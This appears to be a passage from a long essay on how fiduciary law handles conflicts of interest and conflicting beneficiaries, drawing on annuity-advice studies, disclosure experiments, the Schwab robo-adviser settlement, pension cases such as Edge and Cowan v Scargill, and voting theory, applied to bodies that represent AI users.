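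Lange applies the scheme to companies that run AI assistants, which he argues owe fiduciary duties to their users. A company that earns more when people spend longer with its assistant has a reason to train it to keep them talking. His proposals include separating the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who decide how the assistant treats users, having outsiders review the training, and recording the reasons for each decision. He classes these as neutralisation, because the company still wants the engagement. He also thinks they may not work. A human financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas an engagement measure may be part of what the assistant learns to maximise. Separating the two teams would not remove it, and if nothing else could, the company would have to stop optimising for engagement in that way.

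Apart from the lawyer whose clients are suing each other, these examples involve self-interest. A fiduciary with no personal stake can still face a conflict if it owes duties to two principals who want different things. The solicitor in *Mothew* was in this position because he acted for both the buyers of a property and their lender. Lord Justice Millett explained that a fiduciary needs the informed consent of both principals before acting for both. The fiduciary must then serve each as faithfully as if there were no other, and if that becomes impossible, must stop acting for at least one, and preferably both.

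Taking away the fiduciary's profit does little to resolve a conflict of duties, since there may be no profit to take. Separate teams can help if each principal gets its own. But an institution that exists to serve both sides, as the German collecting society VG Wort serves authors and publishers, cannot drop one without becoming a different institution. Trust law treats rival beneficiaries of a single trust as a different case and expects the trustee to stay and be impartial.

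### Does the duty change what advisers do?

The best evidence comes from the sale of annuities in the United States. With a deferred annuity, a customer pays an insurer now in return for income later. The products are complicated. The insurer usually pays the adviser a commission that varies by product, so the adviser may earn more by recommending a worse one.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) tests whether brokers sell better products when they owe their clients a fiduciary duty. Registered investment advisers owe this duty in every US state, but brokers who sell the same annuities owe it only in some, depending on state court decisions. The paper compares individual sales by both kinds of seller on either side of state borders, where customers and local economies are similar. If brokers sell better products where they owe the duty,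 and registered advisers show no such difference, the duty is the likely cause.

They found that the duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by 25 basis points, or a quarter of a percentage point. That is about $250 a year on a $100,000 investment, and it compounds until retirement. The duty also reduced entry by affected firms by 16 per cent.

The fall in entry makes the improvement in advice harder to interpret. A fiduciary duty could raise firms' fixed costs, for example by requiring more compliance staff, and average quality could then change only because some firms stay out of the market. The duty could also make bad advice more expensive to give, because bad advice leads to lawsuits. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate these effects and found that both mattered. In their simulations, stricter versions of the duty continued to improve advice. But sales records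 cover only people who bought something, so they don't show what happened to people who wanted advice and could not find an adviser.

In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied variable annuities, whose value depends on the performance of underlying investments. Insurers paid brokers commissions ranging from zero to more than 10 per cent of the customer's investment, and tended to pay more for products with higher charges. Sales were roughly five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

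In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. Egan, Ge and Tang found that sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52 per cent after the department proposed the rule. Insurers also made relatively more low-cost products available, and they estimate that investors were better off overall. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, so much of this change anticipated a duty that never fully took effect. A comparison over time is weaker evidence than a comparison across a border, because other things in the industry were changing too. Still, the two studies used different methods and their findings agree.

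### What happens when advisers disclose

Regulators often prefer a milder approach, letting advisers keep a conflict of interest but requiring them to disclose it so that clients can discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people manage to do this. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, guessed its value, and earned money for accuracy. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers also earned money when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and the experimenters told only some of the guessers about this.

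Advisers suggested about $16 on average when their interests matched the guesser's, about $20 when they had a hidden conflict, and about $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Guessers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. Disclosure therefore left the guessers with less money and the advisers with more. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

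The same three researchers found the pattern again in 2011 with estimates of house prices. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private.

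Other experiments are more favorable to disclosure. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Ismayilov and Potters found what the title states. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict tended to reject it, and their advice improved. Disclosure seems to help most when it leads advisers to eliminate the conflict, and least when they cannot avoid it. All of these experiments are small games between strangers, though, and a real adviser who depends on repeat business might behave better.

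### A conflict inside an algorithm

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios is an automated adviser, or robo-adviser, from the American brokerage firm Charles Schwab. Customers answer questions about their goals and tolerance for risk, and software spreads their money across a set of funds. Schwab advertised the service as having no advisory fee. It kept about 6 to 30 per cent of each portfolio in cash and moved that cash to its own bank. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest borrowers paid and the much lower interest it paid customers.

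In June 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that three Schwab companies would pay $187 million to settle charges over this arrangement. Between 2015 and 2018, Schwab had told customers that it used a disciplined method to set the amount of cash and that the service sought the best returns. The SEC found that Schwab had predicted in its internal analysis that under most market conditions the cash would leave customers with less money for the same risk. The SEC's head of enforcement said the company had based the cash level on how much it wanted to earn. Schwab settled without admitting or denying the findings.

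The conflict of interest was in the cash level, which people set before the software gave anyone advice. The software earned no commission and could apply the same setting to every customer. Customers could see the cash in their accounts but could not easily learn why it was there. Checking whether the program followed its instructions would also have missed the conflict, because it was in the instructions themselves.

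Lange's contrast between financial advice and AI assistants therefore looks too sharp, since Schwab's interest was part of the recommendation itself. But investigators could find the cash setting, trace who had chosen it and calculate what it cost. An interest in engagement that has influenced millions of training examples would be harder to isolate. The settlement also concerned what Schwab had failed to disclose, not whether a robo-adviser may hold cash at its owner's bank. Given the coin-jar experiments, a clearer warning might not have helped customers much.

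### From one client to thousands

Most of this evidence concerns one adviser and one client. An annuity buyer may have much of their savings at stake, which is reason enough to complain and sometimes to sue. Individual members of a large group rarely have that much at stake, so a body that represents AI users would face less pressure from the same duty than an annuity broker does. A public enforcer can supply some of that pressure. The SEC, for example, could demand Schwab's internal analyses, which no ordinary customer would have seen.

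The no-profit rule suits large groups fairly well. Recovering damages for a million people requires working out what each of them lost, whereas a claim for the fiduciary's profit needs only one figure, which should be in the fiduciary's own accounts. The fiduciary also cannot defend itself by arguing that some members lost nothing, though someone still has to bring the claim and divide the money.

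Informed consent works poorly for intermediaries with many members, because most members will not answer and treating silence as permission would let the fiduciary approve its own conflicts. Company law offers one substitute, a vote by directors with no stake in the deal. Langbein points out that companies have an advantage here over many trusts because they have several directors. Members often cannot leave an intermediary as easily as shareholders can leave a company, so its independent directors would matter more. Publishing conflicts would still be useful, mainly because regulators and journalists might read about them.

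American pension law already allows conflicted fiduciaries to act for large groups. Company executives can serve as trustees of the company's pension plan, and Langbein cites *Donovan v. Bierwirth* (1982) as the leading case on what loyalty requires of them. In that case, executives of the aircraft maker Grumman who were also trustees of its pension plan had used the plan's money to buy Grumman shares while the company was fighting off a takeover. The court accepted that trustees may make a decision that also benefits the company, but only after a careful and impartial investigation into what is best for the plan's members. It thought these trustees should at least have taken independent advice, and perhaps stepped aside until the takeover fight ended. This is close to Langbein's best interest test, and it works for pensions partly because the members all want their pensions paid. If the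 people being represented wanted opposite things from an AI company, a conflicted representative would have an easier excuse, because almost any deal could be in the best interest of some of them.

The benefits of loyalty are also harder to measure outside finance. Economists can calculate the return on an annuity, but they have no comparable figure for how well somebody has represented a town or a profession. Losing intermediaries could also do more harm than it does in finance. Losing 16 per cent of new entrants matters less in a market with many brokers than in one with few firms to begin with, such as the European market for data intermediaries. A strict duty might improve the conduct of every body that agreed to represent AI users but leave most users without a representative.

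## The duty of impartiality between beneficiaries

A trustee with no personal stake in a decision may still have to choose between beneficiaries who want different things. The rules against conflicts and profits don't help with that choice, so trust law adds a duty of impartiality. The standard US wording is section 803 of the Uniform Trust Code, which applies to any trust with two or more beneficiaries. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 803*, which follows it closely, requires the trustee to "act impartially in investing, managing and distributing the trust property", with "due regard" to the beneficiaries' respective interests.

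Those interests are whatever the trust gives each person, and they may be very unequal. Suppose a mother leaves money for her disabled son's care, with anything left at his death going to her daughter. A trustee who spends nine-tenths of the fund on the son may still have given the daughter due regard, because the trust's purpose is to care for him. The trustee would fail in the duty by refusing the son a wheelchair to protect the inheritance, or by buying him a speedboat without considering his sister's interest.

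The Illinois General Assembly's *760 ILCS 3/803* requires trustees to treat beneficiaries equitably in light of the trust's purposes, including any sign that the founder meant to favour someone. According to an official comment on a related 2018 uniform act, reproduced by the Colorado Bar Association, a founder can change the degree of impartiality without abolishing the duty.

### The pension surplus in *Edge*

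The leading English authority on favouring one group of beneficiaries is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Edge & Ors v Pension Ombudsman & Anor* (1999). In 1993 the trustees of a pension fund for industrial training boards learned that it had a surplus of £29.9 million, large enough to put part of its tax exemption at risk. They kept about £9.5 million in reserve. They used £10.9 million of the rest to lower employers' contributions, £2.9 million to lower employees' contributions, and £6.6 million to give extra pension rights to members still in service on 1 April 1994. Existing pensioners got only their usual cost-of-living increases.

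Eric Nicholson had worked for one of the employers for more than 25 years and was due to lose his job on 31 December 1993. He missed the extra pension by three months, while recent recruits who had contributed little or nothing to the surplus would receive it. He complained to the Pensions Ombudsman, who decides disputes about pension schemes. The ombudsman accepted that trustees may leave some beneficiaries out, but found that these trustees had shown "undue partiality" towards the current workforce and declared the changes invalid.

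The High Court overturned his decision, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The High Court judge could not see what "undue" added, since trustees are entitled to prefer some beneficiaries to others. A court can step in if trustees used their power for an improper purpose, relied on irrelevant matters, ignored relevant ones, or reached a decision that no reasonable trustees could have reached, but not merely because it would have divided the money differently.

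The Court of Appeal said that the "so-called duty to act impartially" was no more than this ordinary duty to use a power properly. It also listed what trustees with a surplus should normally consider:

- how the surplus arose, and whose contributions produced it
- the main purpose of the scheme
- whether the employers can afford the contributions
- whether the scheme still attracts the workers whose contributions it needs
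- whether pensions have kept up with the cost of living

The trustees decide how much each factor matters. Here they could reasonably give weight to the recession employers were facing and the fact that pensions already rose with prices.

Bargaining power also influenced the result. The changes needed the consent of three-quarters of the employers, so the trustees proposed something employers would like, and the court thought they were entitled to accept a partial gain rather than get nothing. The same reasoning would protect a body that negotiated with an AI company on behalf of the company's users. If the company offered better terms only to the customers it most wanted to keep, the body could accept without winning anything for the others, provided it had considered them and had a reason connected with its purpose.

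Nicholson's best argument may have been that the surplus came partly from people who would get none of it. The ombudsman made no finding on this point. If he had found that the trustees never considered it, their decision would have been much harder to defend. The burden of proof was on the person challenging the decision, but a court may draw its own conclusions when trustees don't explain something that calls for an explanation.

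Challenges to the result itself seldom succeed. Norton Rose Fulbright's *To the victor the spoils* describes the test for a "perverse" decision as a high bar. HSF Kramer's *London High Court considers trustee decision making processes* (2017) reports a judge's remark that it was "less easy" to find cases in which trustees had followed a proper process and still failed in their duty. This may be because a proper process usually leads to reasonable decisions or because courts do not examine the outcome closely, and the case law cannot show which.

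*Edge revisited*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, discusses a later complaint that the ombudsman rejected on *Edge* principles, and urges trustees to keep thorough minutes. This is sensible advice, but it also shows how a well-advised trustee could decide first and write up the considerations afterwards.

### Income now or capital later

The classic conflict is between someone who receives a trust's income now and someone who receives its capital later. Suppose a man leaves $1,000,000 in trust. His widow receives the income for 20 years, and then his daughter from an earlier marriage receives whatever remains. Traditionally, interest and dividends count as income, while growth in the investments' value counts as capital, which American lawyers call principal. The trustee therefore divides the money between the two women by choosing the investments.

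The table compares three policies, assuming steady returns and ignoring tax and fees.

| Policy | Widow's first payment | Widow's total over 20 years | Left for the daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds yielding 5 per cent, with no growth | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Shares yielding 2 per cent and growing 5 per cent | $20,000 | about $661,000 | about $2.65 million |
| The same shares, paying out 4 per cent of the fund's value each year | $40,000 | about $1.07 million | about $1.81 million |

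Bonds suit the widow, but the daughter gets back only the original $1,000,000, which would buy what about $610,000 buys today if prices rose by 2.5 per cent a year. Shares suit the daughter because the capital grows to about $2.65 million ($1,000,000 × 1.05²⁰), but the widow's dividends do not reach $50,000 until the twentieth year.

Bonds also reduce the total return, because they earn 5 per cent a year and the shares earn 7. The 1994 Uniform Prudent Investor Act encouraged American trustees to invest for total return, whether it came from dividends or growth. The ACTEC Foundation's *The New Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act* explains that this created a dilemma for trustees who still had to pay somebody the income. The response in 1997 was a power to adjust, which lets trustees move money between income and principal.

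According to an explanation published by the Maine Legislature, the trustee first chooses a prudent portfolio, and then reallocates the return if the portfolio favours one beneficiary too heavily. In the example, the trustee would buy the shares, collect $20,000 in dividends and move another $20,000 from principal to income. The widow would receive $40,000 in the first year, and the principal would grow to $1,030,000 instead of $1,050,000.

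States attach different conditions to this power. The Utah Code's *Fiduciary's power to adjust* (2023) lets a trustee adjust without court approval but requires a record of the adjustment. Florida Statutes' *Fla. Stat. 738.203* limits the power to independent persons, which guards against trustees adjusting in their own favour. In Alabama, a trustee could adjust only if the trust document expressly allowed it, until the Alabama Legislature's *SB178* (2026) dropped that requirement.

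A unitrust does something similar by formula, paying out a fixed percentage of the fund's value each year, whether the return comes from income or capital gains. With a payout of 4 per cent and a total return of 7 per cent, the fund grows by 3 per cent a year, reaching about $1.81 million after 20 years ($1,000,000 × 1.03²⁰). The widow and the daughter now both want the fund to grow, so they have less reason to disagree over whether to hold bonds or shares. On these figures, both end up with more than they would have had from bonds. But the widow receives less than the bonds would have paid her in each of the first eight years, and if the shares lost half their value, her next payment would also halve.

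The widow and daughter can still disagree about the payout percentage. According to the ACTEC Foundation, about two-thirds of American states have unitrust statutes, and federal tax regulations accept payouts of 3 to 5 per cent. At 3 per cent, the widow would start with $30,000 a year and the daughter would eventually get about $2.19 million. At 5 per cent, the widow would start with $50,000 a year and the daughter would get about $1.49 million. The choice within this range can change the daughter's inheritance by about $700,000, and the duty of impartiality does not determine which percentage to choose.

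The power to adjust also leaves open how to weigh a larger income for the widow against a larger inheritance for the daughter. Utah's current law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, directs trustees to consider all the factors they think are relevant, including some that the statute lists, but doesn't specify how to make this trade-off. The husband could have settled the matter by writing down whom he mainly wanted to provide for.

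### Conflicts between whole groups

The widow and the daughter could each hire a lawyer and negotiate. Thousands of people cannot each do that, but the law has several ways to protect a group whose interests differ from another group's.

One option is consent, though Kolt thinks getting it from every principal of a popular AI system would be highly impractical, if not impossible. He argues that developers should give up the goal of "single-minded loyalty" and aim for agents that promote a plurality of interests, but he leaves open whose interests.

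People can more easily agree to a procedure before they know whom it will favour. The pension scheme in *Edge* worked roughly like this. Its rules provided for trustees nominated by the employers, the employees and an older closed fund, but none from among the pensioners who lost out. The Court of Appeal did not require the trustees to justify their decision just because the pensioners had no seat. It reasoned that the scheme's founders had chosen this composition and relied on the trustees to consider everyone. The rules are weak support for that inference, since most members probably never read them.

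Separate representation gives each group of beneficiaries its own representative. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a huge asbestos class settlement, partly because the same representatives had acted both for people who were already ill and for people who had been exposed but were still healthy. Those who were ill wanted generous payments at once, while the others needed a fund that would last for decades.

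A federal appeals court in New York applied the same principle to freelance writers in 2011. Publishers had put the writers' articles into electronic databases without permission, and the proposed settlement capped the total payout at $18 million. If claims exceeded the cap, payments to owners of unregistered copyrights would be cut first. The court held that these owners should have had their own representatives and lawyers. Similar divisions could arise in any deal between writers and an AI company.

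It is hard to know how finely to divide beneficiaries into groups with distinct interests. The Court of Appeal counted at least four interests in Nicholson's complaint: members who left before the contribution cuts, members like him who left between the cuts and the pension increase, members who stayed, and the employers. The ombudsman had heard only from Nicholson and the trustees. The court held that the ombudsman should not have taken the case, because his order would have removed benefits from employees who had no chance to defend them and whom the order could not bind. If one of those employees had retired and sued for the extra pension, the trustees would have had no defence.

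Some beneficiaries cannot choose a representative because they are children, lack mental capacity or have not been born. The Uniform Trust Code allows someone with a substantially identical interest to represent them if there is no conflict between the two. If nobody suitable exists, a court can appoint a representative, traditionally called a guardian ad litem. A guardian for unborn grandchildren might oppose a plan to spend the family's fund on the living. The guardian cannot consult the grandchildren but can read in the trust document what they are due. A guardian for future users of an AI system would have no such document unless the system's founders wrote one.

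A trustee with a conflict of interest can also withdraw from a decision. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pensions Ombudsman Ms E PO 22369 Ombudsman overturns SSAS trustees decision* describes a small pension scheme whose trustees had no system for managing such conflicts. The ombudsman found that they should have handed the decision to an independent person. In a 2022 case reported by Wilberforce Chambers, an independent trustee decided to pay a death benefit to a woman who was also a trustee of the scheme, despite fierce opposition from the dead man's son. The independent trustee asked the High Court to approve the decision, and it did.

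Withdrawal makes a decision easier to trust, but the independent person still has to decide. Withdrawal also has limits in bodies that draw their trustees from the people they serve. In *Edge*, some trustees were employees who would gain from the changes, and the ombudsman wanted them to repay their benefits. The High Court judge called this "quite simply ridiculous", because the rules required some trustees to be current employees. Similarly, members of a council of AI users could hardly withdraw from every decision that affected users.

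### What a designer can take from the rule

Parts of this law would translate fairly directly into the rules of a representative body or the specification of an AI system. A designer can list factors that must never count, such as how much a member pays or how loudly a member complains. With software, a tester can change one of these factors, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes, which is hard to do with a human committee.

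The designer can also require the decision-maker to consider certain matters, as the Court of Appeal did for pension trustees. For an AI system that recommends a town's budget, these might include the effect on each neighbourhood, how earlier budgets treated it, and the cost to future residents. No such list is likely to be complete. A ruling on pension surpluses, reported in A&O Shearman's *Pensions in dispute March 2025* (2025), suggests that even the interests of non-beneficiaries may be relevant.

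A requirement to record reasons gives a court or auditor something to examine. The record is useful only if those reasons produced the decision, and a language model can write a persuasive case for either side of a dispute. Tests of how the system's decisions change when the facts change would therefore be better evidence of impartiality than its explanations.

How much weight each principal's interests should get remains unsettled. A vote on the weights would run into the known paradoxes of voting, and most disputes about AI are harder to reduce to money than the widow's. In *Edge*, the Court of Appeal left the weighing to the trustees because they were likely to know the scheme and its members far better than any judge. Nobody has yet shown that an AI system deserves the same deference. If its designer fixes the weights in advance, the designer makes the choice that the court left to twenty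 trustees, and the people affected need to know who authorised that choice.

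## What fiduciary law can and cannot do about conflicting preferences

The trustees in *Edge* were dividing money, and everyone affected wanted more of it. Some groups, though, disagree about what they want. The law mostly avoids aggregation (turning many people's preferences or interests into one decision or ranking) by treating all the beneficiaries as though they had the same interest.

### A standard interest

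The leading English case is *Cowan v Scargill and Others* (1984), about the pension scheme for British coal miners. Arthur Scargill, the president of the miners' union, and the other union trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless the fund stopped increasing its overseas investments and stayed out of industries, such as oil, that competed with coal. Sir Robert Megarry ruled against them. Trustees must act in the best interests of present and future beneficiaries, "holding the scales impartially" between different classes of them. When a trust exists to provide financial benefits, that normally means seeking the best financial return. Many of the beneficiaries were retired miners, widows and children, who had little to gain from a bigger coal industry.

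Megarry therefore did not need to know how many miners agreed with Scargill. He did allow an exception where, for example, all the beneficiaries were adults who strongly condemned alcohol or armaments, since they might be better off with a lower return from other investments. He expected such cases to be very rare, and in a fund with thousands of members a single dissenter would rule the exception out.

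*Revisiting Cowan v Scargill* notes that the judgment has attracted a lot of criticism and that the Law Commission has suggested it could be disregarded. But the Commission's test, which Avon's lawyers applied, requires trustees to find out what members think, while the strict reading of *Cowan* does not.

The prudent investor rule in American trust law, as Benthall and Shekman explain, defines the beneficiaries' interests by modern portfolio theory, so the trustee's job is to get the best return for the risk taken. If one beneficiary wants the trust to sell certain shares for political reasons, the trustee does not necessarily have to comply.

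A standard interest works fairly well for money because people can spend money on whatever they value. A pacifist and a retired general can both do more with £110 than with £100, so the trustee does not need to know what either of them values. The assumption of a standard interest is usually close enough to the truth, although the pacifist may care how the fund earned the extra £10, and people can want their money at different times, like the widow and daughter in the earlier example.

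Most of what people want from AI companies has no such common measure. Suppose a company wants to train its models on a group of writers' books. Some writers want a fee, some want credit, and some don't want their books used at all. A representative who assumed they all wanted the highest fee would be siding with the first group.

A standard could still protect interests that nearly all users share. Benthall and Shekman imagine a "prudent user rule" based on research into addiction and well-being. Under this rule, a social media company would be negligent if it treated time spent on its service as a measure of users' best interests. They also warn that privacy preferences vary a lot and that a single standard may lead designers to ignore the differences.

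### A majority that goes in circles

The alternative is to ask people what they want. Suppose an association of 300 writers has to respond to an AI company. It can refuse (R), license its members' books for pay (P), or license them for a lower fee with conditions such as credit for authors (C). The members fall into three equal groups.

| Group | Ranking | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 objectors | R, P, C | They oppose licensing, and think that conditions would be unenforceable and only reduce the fee |
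| 100 earners | P, C, R | They want the income |
| 100 credit-seekers | C, R, P | They want credit, and would rather refuse than license without it |

Refusing beats licensing for pay by 200 votes to 100, because the objectors and the credit-seekers prefer it. Licensing for pay beats licensing with conditions by the same margin, with the support of the objectors and the earners. But licensing with conditions also beats refusing by that margin, because the earners and the credit-seekers prefer it. Whichever option the association chooses, two-thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

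The board could try to settle the matter with two votes, putting the winner of the first against the remaining option. If it starts with R against P, R wins and then loses to C. If it starts with P against C, P wins and then loses to R. If it starts with C against R, C wins and then loses to P. The option introduced last always wins, so a board that controls the order can pick the result even though every member votes honestly.

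Cycles like this arise only when people disagree in particular ways. If all the writers saw licensing with conditions as a compromise, so that nobody ranked it last, no cycle could occur. Questions about how much to spend or save often have a compromise like this, because most people prefer amounts closer to their ideal. Disputes about what a group should aim for are less likely to have one.

### Arrow's theorem

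Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not specific to majority voting. His theorem covers any method that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, for any finite group of at least two people. In its standard form, it shows that no method can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always gives a complete and consistent group ranking, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z.
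- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y, and not on where they put any other option.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's preference, whatever everyone else thinks.

A fiduciary who asks its principals to rank their options therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions. Majority voting on pairs can produce inconsistent rankings, as the writers found. Methods that award points for each place on the ballot violate the third condition, so adding an option with no chance of winning can change which of the others wins. Whoever writes the questions can therefore influence the result. If the association's board leaves C off the ballot, the writers choose R. If it leaves off R, they choose P, and if it leaves off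 P, they choose C.

The prudent investor rule does not meet the second condition, because a trustee who follows it strictly would rank investments by risk and return even if every beneficiary wanted something else. Megarry's exception meets the condition when all the beneficiaries share the same strict views, but such a group has no disagreement to resolve.

Many groups have a clear favourite that would win under any sensible voting method. But because of the theorem, a fiduciary cannot promise in advance that its method will satisfy all four conditions.

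### Why members may not answer honestly

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved another theorem in the 1970s. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance, where voters may have any preferences and at least three options could win. Under any such rule, either one voter can always choose the winner, or a voter can sometimes get a result they like better by submitting a false ranking.

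The writers' association illustrates this too. Suppose the board starts with R against P. If everyone votes honestly, C, the objectors' last choice, eventually wins. But if 51 of the 100 objectors vote for P in the first round, P beats R by 151 to 149 and then beats C by 200 to 100, so the objectors get their second choice. The board would see a majority for paid licensing over refusal, even though 200 members prefer refusal.

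Members may vote strategically, so a fiduciary that follows their votes may be acting on preferences the members don't have. Strategic voting also favours members who understand the rules and can predict how others will vote, so in a real association a large publisher would probably do better than a part-time poet.

Benthall and Shekman suggest separating the assessment of people's interests from the step that combines them, and advise against systems that keep learning from users while they operate. These measures make manipulation harder, but a fiduciary that relies less on what people tell it has to rely more on its own view of their interests. Another remedy is to hold a simple majority vote between only two options, because then nobody gains by voting against their real preference, though someone still has to choose the options.

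### Approval voting

Under approval voting, each person marks every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. Benthall and Shekman discuss a proposal to use it for the highest-level decisions in AI design, on the grounds that it is less prone to manipulation and aims to maximise consent. It seems to suit a fiduciary, which often needs a decision that most members find acceptable more than one that some strongly prefer.

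Approval ballots contain different information from rankings, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to them directly. But the result depends on where each person sets the cutoff for approval. Suppose the objectors approve of both R and P, and everyone else approves only of their first choice. P then wins with 200 approvals to 100 each for R and C. If instead the earners approve of both P and C, and everyone else approves only of their first choice, C wins, even though nobody's ranking has changed.

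Choosing which options to approve is also a strategic decision. An objector who expects R to lose should approve P to keep out C, but one who thinks R can win should not. Gibbard's original result covers any voting procedure that does not use chance, including approval voting. With three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, some voters will always need to guess how the others will vote.

### Adding up utilities

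Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. The utilitarian approach is to assign each option a number for its utility to each person, then choose the option with the highest total.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known formal argument for ranking a group's options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Expected utility theory values a gamble by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Harsanyi assumed that the preferences of each member and of the group fit this theory, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant.

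The theorem does not determine the weights, which is a serious gap for a fiduciary. A person's choices between gambles fix their utilities only up to a choice of scale, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The table gives one set of utilities for a typical writer in each group.

| | R | P | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objector | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Earner | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Credit-seeker | 4 | 0 | 10 |
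| Total | 14 | **15** | 12 |
| Total with the credit-seeker's numbers doubled | 18 | 15 | **22** |

Licensing for pay has the highest total under the first set of numbers. Doubling the credit-seekers' numbers gives licensing with conditions the highest total, even though the new numbers describe exactly the same choices by those people, including choices between gambles. To choose between the two totals, the fiduciary has to decide whether credit matters more to the credit-seekers than money does to the earners, and data about each person's own choices can't settle that. Amartya Sen also objected that utilities derived from gambles may not measure how well off people are at all.

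A fiduciary could adopt a convention for comparing members' preferences, such as scoring each member's best option 10 and worst option 0. This prevents members from gaining influence by exaggerating how much they care overall, but it treats someone with a mild preference the same as someone whose livelihood is at stake. Asking what members would pay is no better, because rich members can pay more.

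### Leaving some options unranked

The third approach uses a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Benthall and Shekman describe work that uses partial orders to get around impossibility theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people. They think that not requiring a complete ranking eases some of a designer's burden.

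The most cautious partial order ranks one option above another only if every member agrees. Suppose the AI company also offers to take the books without payment or conditions. All 300 writers would presumably rather be paid, so the association can justifiably reject that offer. But the members disagree about every pair among R, P and C, so the partial order leaves those three options unranked. The board must still use its own discretion to choose among them.

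A rule that required less than unanimity would rank more pairs of options. A three-quarters majority rule would still leave the writers' three options unranked, and a three-fifths rule would bring back the cycle.

Leaving such cases to the fiduciary is close to what the Court of Appeal did in *Edge*. It makes clear which decisions the members have made and which they haven't. For an AI system, though, someone has to specify what happens when the ranking doesn't settle a case. The system might ask a person, choose at random, or leave things as they are. Leaving things as they are gives the objectors what they wanted, even though it looks neutral, because it means refusing the writers.

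### When a Dutch pension fund asked its members

Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, a pension fund for Dutch retail workers, has let its members make binding decisions about its investments. Members cannot switch to another fund, and poor returns can reduce their pensions. In *Get Real!* (2021), Bauer, Ruof and Smeets studied the first vote, held in June 2018. The fund was already pressing companies to improve on three of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and it asked members whether to add a fourth, on responsible consumption and production. The board promised to carry out the majority's choice.

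Of the 24,776 members invited, 1,669 (6.7 per cent) voted. Of those who voted, 67.9 per cent wanted the fourth goal, 10.8 per cent did not, and 21.2 per cent had no opinion. Even among members who expected it to lower returns, 58 per cent were in favour. It made no difference whether the question asked about adding the goal or leaving it out, which suggests that many voters had a real preference. The fund held talks with 568 companies in 2019, up from 394 the year before.

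The low turnout is a weakness. Voters were about eight years older than the average member and earned more. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets point out that older and richer people were less likely to support sustainable investing, so these differences probably did not inflate the result. Green voters were somewhat overrepresented. Members also could not vote to reject sustainable investing altogether, because the researchers could not find a large fund that did no sustainable investing and would allow a real vote.

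The researchers offered only two substantive choices because a third would have given people a reason to vote strategically. A later vote at the same fund had three. *Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 randomly selected members first spent three days hearing from experts and talking to each other. Over the three days, the share with no opinion about expanding sustainable investing fell from 66.7 to 16.3 per cent, and the share supporting it rose from 23.8 to 62.8 per cent. Their willingness to give up returns for social benefits changed little. So a quick survey may be a poor guide to what people would think given time to consider the question. However, these members had volunteered for three days of discussion, and only 154 of the 20,000 invited had expressed interest.

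The group recommended more impact investing, the financing of projects with an explicit social or environmental aim as well as a financial one. The board then asked the wider membership whether to stop, maintain or expand it, and 13,619 people took part. Of those who gave an answer other than "I do not know", 47.9 per cent chose to expand, 38.6 per cent to maintain and 15.6 per cent to stop. (The published figures add up to slightly more than 100.) The fund committed to raising its impact investments from €300 million to €1.2 billion.

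Expanding was the most popular choice but did not have a majority. People who wanted to stop impact investing would presumably have preferred keeping it at the current level to quadrupling it. If so, "maintain" would have beaten "expand" in a two-way vote by about 53 per cent to 47, and the result depended on the voting rule as much as on the voters' preferences. *Investor Democracy* emphasises that more than four in five voters wanted to maintain or expand impact investing, but more than half wanted to maintain or stop it.

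The fund also told some voters, chosen at random, that the 49 members had recommended expansion, which made them 8.6 percentage points more likely to support it. A fiduciary that consults its members has to tell them something about the question, and in a close vote, what it chooses to tell them could decide the result.

### Letting investors direct their own votes

Fund managers have tried letting investors disagree instead. An index fund owns shares in hundreds of companies on behalf of its investors, and its manager normally votes those shares at company meetings. In pass-through voting, investors choose how their part of the fund's shares is voted, usually from a list of policies. If investors who hold 30 per cent of the fund choose one policy, 30 per cent of the fund's votes follow it.

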